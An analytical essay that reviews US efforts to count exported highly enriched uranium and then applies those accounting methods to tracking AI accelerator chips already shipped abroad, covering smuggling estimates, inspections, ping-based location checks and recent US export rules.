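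GAO's reasoning is sound, but an inventory in Washington would do little to help detect theft. The operator, which can check the storeroom against its own books, is the most likely to discover a theft, followed by the national regulator and the IAEA. An American inventory would be better at exposing transfers made without consent and identifying holders whose figures do not match the export record.

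### The NRC's defense in 2014

The NRC repeated several of these arguments in the January 2014 report that contained its count of research reactor HEU. Breaking Energy quotes the NRC as saying that new reconciliation requirements would be "a major change to the status quo" and might not suit other countries' national interests. The NRC again raised reciprocity and the need to protect details of individual sites.

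According to unnamed sources cited by Breaking Energy, the NRC also wanted to avoid raising costs for American companies or making them less competitive. Breaking Energy favored stricter verification, arguing that governments and alliances can change too quickly for the United States to rely on assurances.

In 2011, GAO had already answered the argument for keeping the status quo, writing that a "business-as-usual approach" should not apply to the security of US material abroad. But the NRC's count supports both sides. Regular reports begun decades earlier would have supplied some of the foreign records the NRC lacked. Starting them in 2014 would not have recovered a lost file from the 1960s, but a count of current stocks would have stopped the accounting gap from widening.

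The NRC's licensing process also shows that some reporting was possible without new agreements. The agency's report mentioned non-public checklists that contained "highly detailed information" about HEU inventories, production schedules, waste and scrap. The United States exported 196 kilograms of HEU for civilian use in 2012, up from about 7 kilograms in 2011, so it still had customers it could ask for such data.

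### Bunn's "housekeeping issue"

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear security expert, told Breaking Energy that the gap in the NRC's balance was more of a "housekeeping issue" than a security concern. That was a reasonable judgment about those 1,600 kilograms, but Bunn was not commenting on plutonium or on the sites that American security teams had not visited for decades. His remark is therefore not evidence that the United States could do without an inventory.

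His assessment also depended on the kind of count that GAO had requested. When the agencies wrote their letters in 2011, the latest comprehensive comparison dated from 1993 and had left more than 90 percent of the HEU unverified. Without the later work, an expert would have had much less reason to call the remaining gap a housekeeping matter.

### What the later counts settled

A baseline for US-origin HEU was evidently feasible, since GTRI completed its inventory of the material in June 2013, 22 months after NNSA had called a comprehensive inventory impractical. Department of Energy representatives told GAO that the inventory was a response to GAO's recommendation, and a department document confirmed this.

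However, NNSA had objected to an inventory of all US-obligated material, and GTRI counted only HEU of US origin. The slow progress on plutonium suggests that the practical difficulties were real for other materials. In 2015, GAO was still citing the agencies' view that a full inventory was impractical and unwarranted.

The 2013 inventory also weakens part of GAO's case, because GTRI produced it without the annual facility-level reports that GAO had recommended. Those reports still did not exist three years later. They might make an inventory more accurate and keep it current, but the department did not need them to produce a first version.

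The findings on theft so far favor the agencies. The NRC's count produced no evidence of theft, and GAO did not report that GTRI's inventory had uncovered any. But both counts relied heavily on records, so neither was a strong test of whether material had been stolen.

GAO did not report how much the 2013 inventory cost, so the argument about expense was never settled. It also did not say whether GTRI had found transfers made without US consent. That information would have been the most direct test of GAO's claim that the United States could not tell whether it was exercising its rights.

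### What became of the four requests

| Request in 2011 | Final status | Basis for the status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should consider ordering a full accounting of weapon-usable material | Implemented | HEU inventory in June 2013; plutonium work under way by June 2017 |
| Baseline inventories, then annual facility-level reconciliations, with partners that had no annual exchange | Implemented | The same HEU inventory and plutonium work |
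| Facility-level reports from partners that already had annual reconciliations | Not implemented | No action by September 2016 |
| A central database for overseas inventories | Not implemented | No action by September 2016 |

GAO closed its request to Congress because of actions the Department of Energy had taken, although Congress had not ordered a full accounting. The closest Congress came was a January 2013 law that required the NRC's narrower count of research reactor HEU. GAO's explanation does not mention that law.

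The "implemented" label on the request for baseline inventories is too generous. GAO had asked for a baseline and for annual reconciliations by facility, but its explanation for the label mentions only work on the baseline.

The missing database affects the HEU inventory too. A list completed in June 2013 becomes less accurate each time a reactor burns fuel, a plant downblends HEU or an operator ships material away.

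## Applying the counting methods to AI accelerators already shipped

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the many multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia sells the most, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, partly because they could support military and intelligence work, but nobody kept a public register of where accelerators went.

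A government might want such a register to enforce its export rules, to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI, or to buy back some of the chips. Without a count by holder and site, it could not set a budget, decide whom to approach or tell how much work was left. GTRI had the same problem with uranium.

### A balance for chips

The NRC's balance for exported uranium suggests a way to start, although applying it to chips is an inference from the nuclear record, not an established practice. For chips it becomes:

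N = S − (O + C)

S is the number of chips shipped, O is the number returned, failed or scrapped, and C is the number whose present holders have confirmed that they have them. N is the number not located. The figures in this example are invented:

| Term | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped (S) | 1,000,000 |
| Returned, failed or scrapped (O) | 50,000 |
| Confirmed by holders (C) | 700,000 |
| Not located (N) | 250,000 |

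If actual shipments were 5 percent higher, at 1,050,000, the number of chips not located would rise 20 percent, to 300,000. A 5 percent error in the number of confirmed chips would change it by 35,000, or 14 percent. Even a 50 percent error in the number out of service would change it by only 25,000. The government should therefore focus first on the shipping records.

The 250,000 figure would not be an estimate of smuggling, because it would include chips whose owners had not replied and could miss smuggled chips that a dishonest holder had falsely confirmed. The unverified uranium in the NRC's 1993 survey likewise included material whose holders had not replied.

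### Where chips are easier to count, and where they are harder

Accelerators are discrete objects with serial numbers. Unlike nuclear fuel, they are not consumed in use, and American ones cannot be dissolved together with foreign ones. A government with the sellers' records could match chips one by one instead of comparing totals. If one company sold 20,000 chips to another and both reported them, a comparison of totals would count them twice, but the repeated serial numbers would reveal the error. The government could also list the last known buyer of each of the 250,000 chips not located, which no one could do for the NRC's 1,600 kilograms of unreconciled uranium.

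Other features of the trade make chips harder to count:

| | Exported HEU | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Typical holders | Reactors and fuel plants under national regulators | Cloud companies, other businesses, universities and resellers |
| Change of owner | Transfers abroad need US consent, except within EURATOM | Owners can resell many chips without telling the US government |
| Outside inspectors | IAEA and EURATOM | No equivalent body |
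| Place of use | The reactor that holds the fuel | Often a different country from the hardware |

The serial numbers help only if someone has recorded them at each sale. Nvidia's chips often go to a server manufacturer such as Supermicro or Dell, which may sell the finished servers to a distributor or a data center operator. Nvidia may know which manufacturer received a chip, but a government would need records from the later sellers to find out who has it now.

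The unit of measurement can also cause problems, as it did with kilograms of HEU and kilograms of uranium-235. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, gives many of its totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 60 older A100 chips as 19 H100-equivalents, and 50,000 chips that are mostly newer B200s as about 111,000. A register should record the number of chips of each model, so that their computing power can be calculated from those counts.

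### Chips shipped

Public shipment figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database draws on company earnings commentary, analysts and media reports. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the 15 million total that Epoch published that January. By April, Epoch had described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The two totals may be consistent, since the stock was growing quickly and the percentage is rounded, but neither is precise enough to serve as an inventory.

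Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. If a seller earned $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it sold 1,000,000 chips. If the average price was really $28,500, it sold about 1,053,000. That 5 percent error in the price would add about 53,000 chips to the number not located in the example above. The seller's own shipping records should be far more accurate, so a government with the power to demand them would have little reason to rely on revenue.

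American export records would be a poor substitute because factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced accelerators, which can travel to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US controls can still apply to these accelerators under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology. US rights extend to plutonium formed abroad in a similar way.

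### Chips out of service

There is much less public evidence on chips that have failed or been scrapped. A running total of sales does not show how many chips still work. Sellers' warranty records would help with returns, but they would have to show whether the seller repaired a chip and shipped it again, since that chip could otherwise be counted twice among the shipments.

A buyback would also give owners a reason to turn in dead chips for payment. The program would need to test each chip, or at least record whether it worked. It should also record the date of every disposal. If an owner shows in 2027 that it scrapped 10,000 chips in 2024, the government should correct its starting figure rather than count those chips as removed by the program. GAO made the same argument about old downblending.

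### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Because a few companies buy so many of the chips, the confirmed total would rise quickly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half its data center sales between 2024 and 2026. The largest owners of Nvidia computing power are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. If these companies kept good records, a government could locate a large share of the chips by writing to five head offices. In the 1993 uranium survey, by contrast, large holdings were harder to confirm than small ones.

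The remaining chips would take much more work to count. They would also matter more to anyone looking for smuggling, because a chip that passed through three small resellers is harder to trace than one that Microsoft bought for its own data center.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years. This estimate doesn't measure the share located in China, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) classifies companies by their headquarters, and they may build data centers elsewhere. Its Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips.

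The company that uses a chip may not be the one that owns it. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In September 2026 Epoch AI started a separate database of chip users, which covers five leading developers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a government added the chips that OpenAI reported using to those that Microsoft reported owning, it would count some of them twice. A register therefore needs separate entries for the owner, the user and the address of each chip.

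### Estimates of smuggled chips

In an early estimate extrapolated from known cases, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, later extended that work to 2025, and Epoch built its own model.

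| Estimate | Period | Chips | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Epoch's cumulative figure is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A planner who mistook H100-equivalents for physical chips would expect to find about 40 percent too many. The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch medians are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

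Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, about 157,000. It then lowered that count for allegations that might be wrong and raised it for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also allowed for buyers who did not use the market.

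The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export-side evidence and 700,000 from the Chinese-side evidence. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates aren't fully independent because some cases appear in both sets of evidence.

The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 diverted H100-equivalents had been detected, and these were 80 percent of the total, the total would be about 188,000. If they were only 10 percent, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch considers both rates possible.

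Two cases also account for more than four fifths of the chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In the larger, the Justice Department alleges that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, called it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever (BIS 2026). The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, so the quantity diverted is uncertain even in the best documented case.

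None of these smuggling estimates can replace the balance, because smuggling is only one possible reason that a chip is not located. A government would still have to rule out unanswered letters, unreported resales and bad shipping data. But the estimates would be a useful check. If a register of all the chips left only 50,000 not located, while smuggling estimates were still in the hundreds of thousands, the government should suspect that some holders had confirmed chips they no longer had.

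### A real balance at one company

The other large case is nearly a real example of the chip balance. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported | At least 136,000 |
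| Catalogued at Megaspeed's sites | About 86,000 |
| Not located | About 50,000 |

The gap is 37 percent of the imports, which is too large for a small counting error to explain. Even if the imports were overstated by 5 percent and the catalogued chips understated by 5 percent, about 39,000 chips would still be unaccounted for. But the figures do not show where those chips went. Some could have been in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch allows that none of them may have reached China.

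The case also shows that a seller can physically inventory its customer's equipment. An investigator with the serial numbers of the imported and catalogued chips could identify the missing ones and ask Megaspeed about each batch.

### Who could check the holders' answers

BIS sends officials abroad to carry out end-use checks, which test whether a buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised. BIS (2025) called these checks critical to its work. According to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), BIS carried out more than 1,400 of them in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, an average of about 23 per country. That total covers every kind of controlled product, not just chips.

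Suppose the 250,000 chips in the invented example were in lots of 250, about the size of an order that one Chinese seller described to *The New York Times*. Visiting each lot once would take 1,000 checks, about 70 percent of what BIS did in a year for all goods, and inspectors would have to know where each lot was.

BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The requested funding would raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that even this would not fully close the gap in BIS's resources and that private companies will have to help. For example, BIS could accredit independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

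Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data center lists 10,000 chips and 1 percent are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors could also compare the list with the site's electricity supply. Epoch's January estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents using 10 gigawatts works out to roughly 670 watts each, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 15,000. This test is rough because newer chips are more efficient, but a claim of 50,000 at such a site would justify a visit. Similarly, the Supermicro indictment alleges that the front company could not store or use all the servers it ordered.

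Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits to data centers must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because a holder with a warning could move equipment before the auditors arrived. Equipment could also move between visits during a single count. Two holders could show inspectors the same borrowed servers a week apart, though inspectors who recorded serial numbers would have a good chance of noticing.

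Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. In a ping-based system, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most about 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometers. It could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

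The method works only if the chip can respond and prove its identity. Avellar notes that it could use security features some chips already have, but that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. That is a serious weakness for a buyback, because unused chips in storage might be the easiest to acquire. A chip that didn't reply would stay in the "not located" column, whether it was in storage or with a smuggler.

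*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, favors pings backed by physical inspections. It says that the cost is feasible but that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after several resales.

### What US law requires

As of early December 2026, US export law had no general requirement for chips to report their location. Congress was considering one in the Chip Security Act, which might be added to the annual defense bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods the act would allow, including facility inspections, company attestations and pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called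 the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm his account. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled his support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

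New rules already cover remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had not treated the sale of computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, limits such rentals. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the party knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

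Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use.

The rule applies to some chips already abroad. If a data center starts selling this much computing power to such customers after the chips arrive, it needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. To identify these data centers, a register would have to record who was renting the chips and where the customer's parent company was based, in addition to owners and addresses.

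The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The resulting applications and reports will help document new shipments to these countries but will not provide a full record of earlier ones.

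Some earlier shipments are especially hard to count. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule on worldwide chip exports, which created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. A year later, the department issued guidance to close that opening. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone out in the meantime. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they had, but did not define "bona fide".

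A chip found in China may have been exported legally. Nvidia sold about $18 billion worth of its H20 chip there before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Since January 2026, BIS has also reviewed license applications for more powerful chips, such as the H200, case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An investigator would need the chip's model, shipment date and any license to decide whether someone had broken the law.

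The Chip Security Act would be of limited help in counting existing chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred." On a plain reading, a chip already installed in a foreign data center would not need one until someone moved it or transferred it to a new holder.
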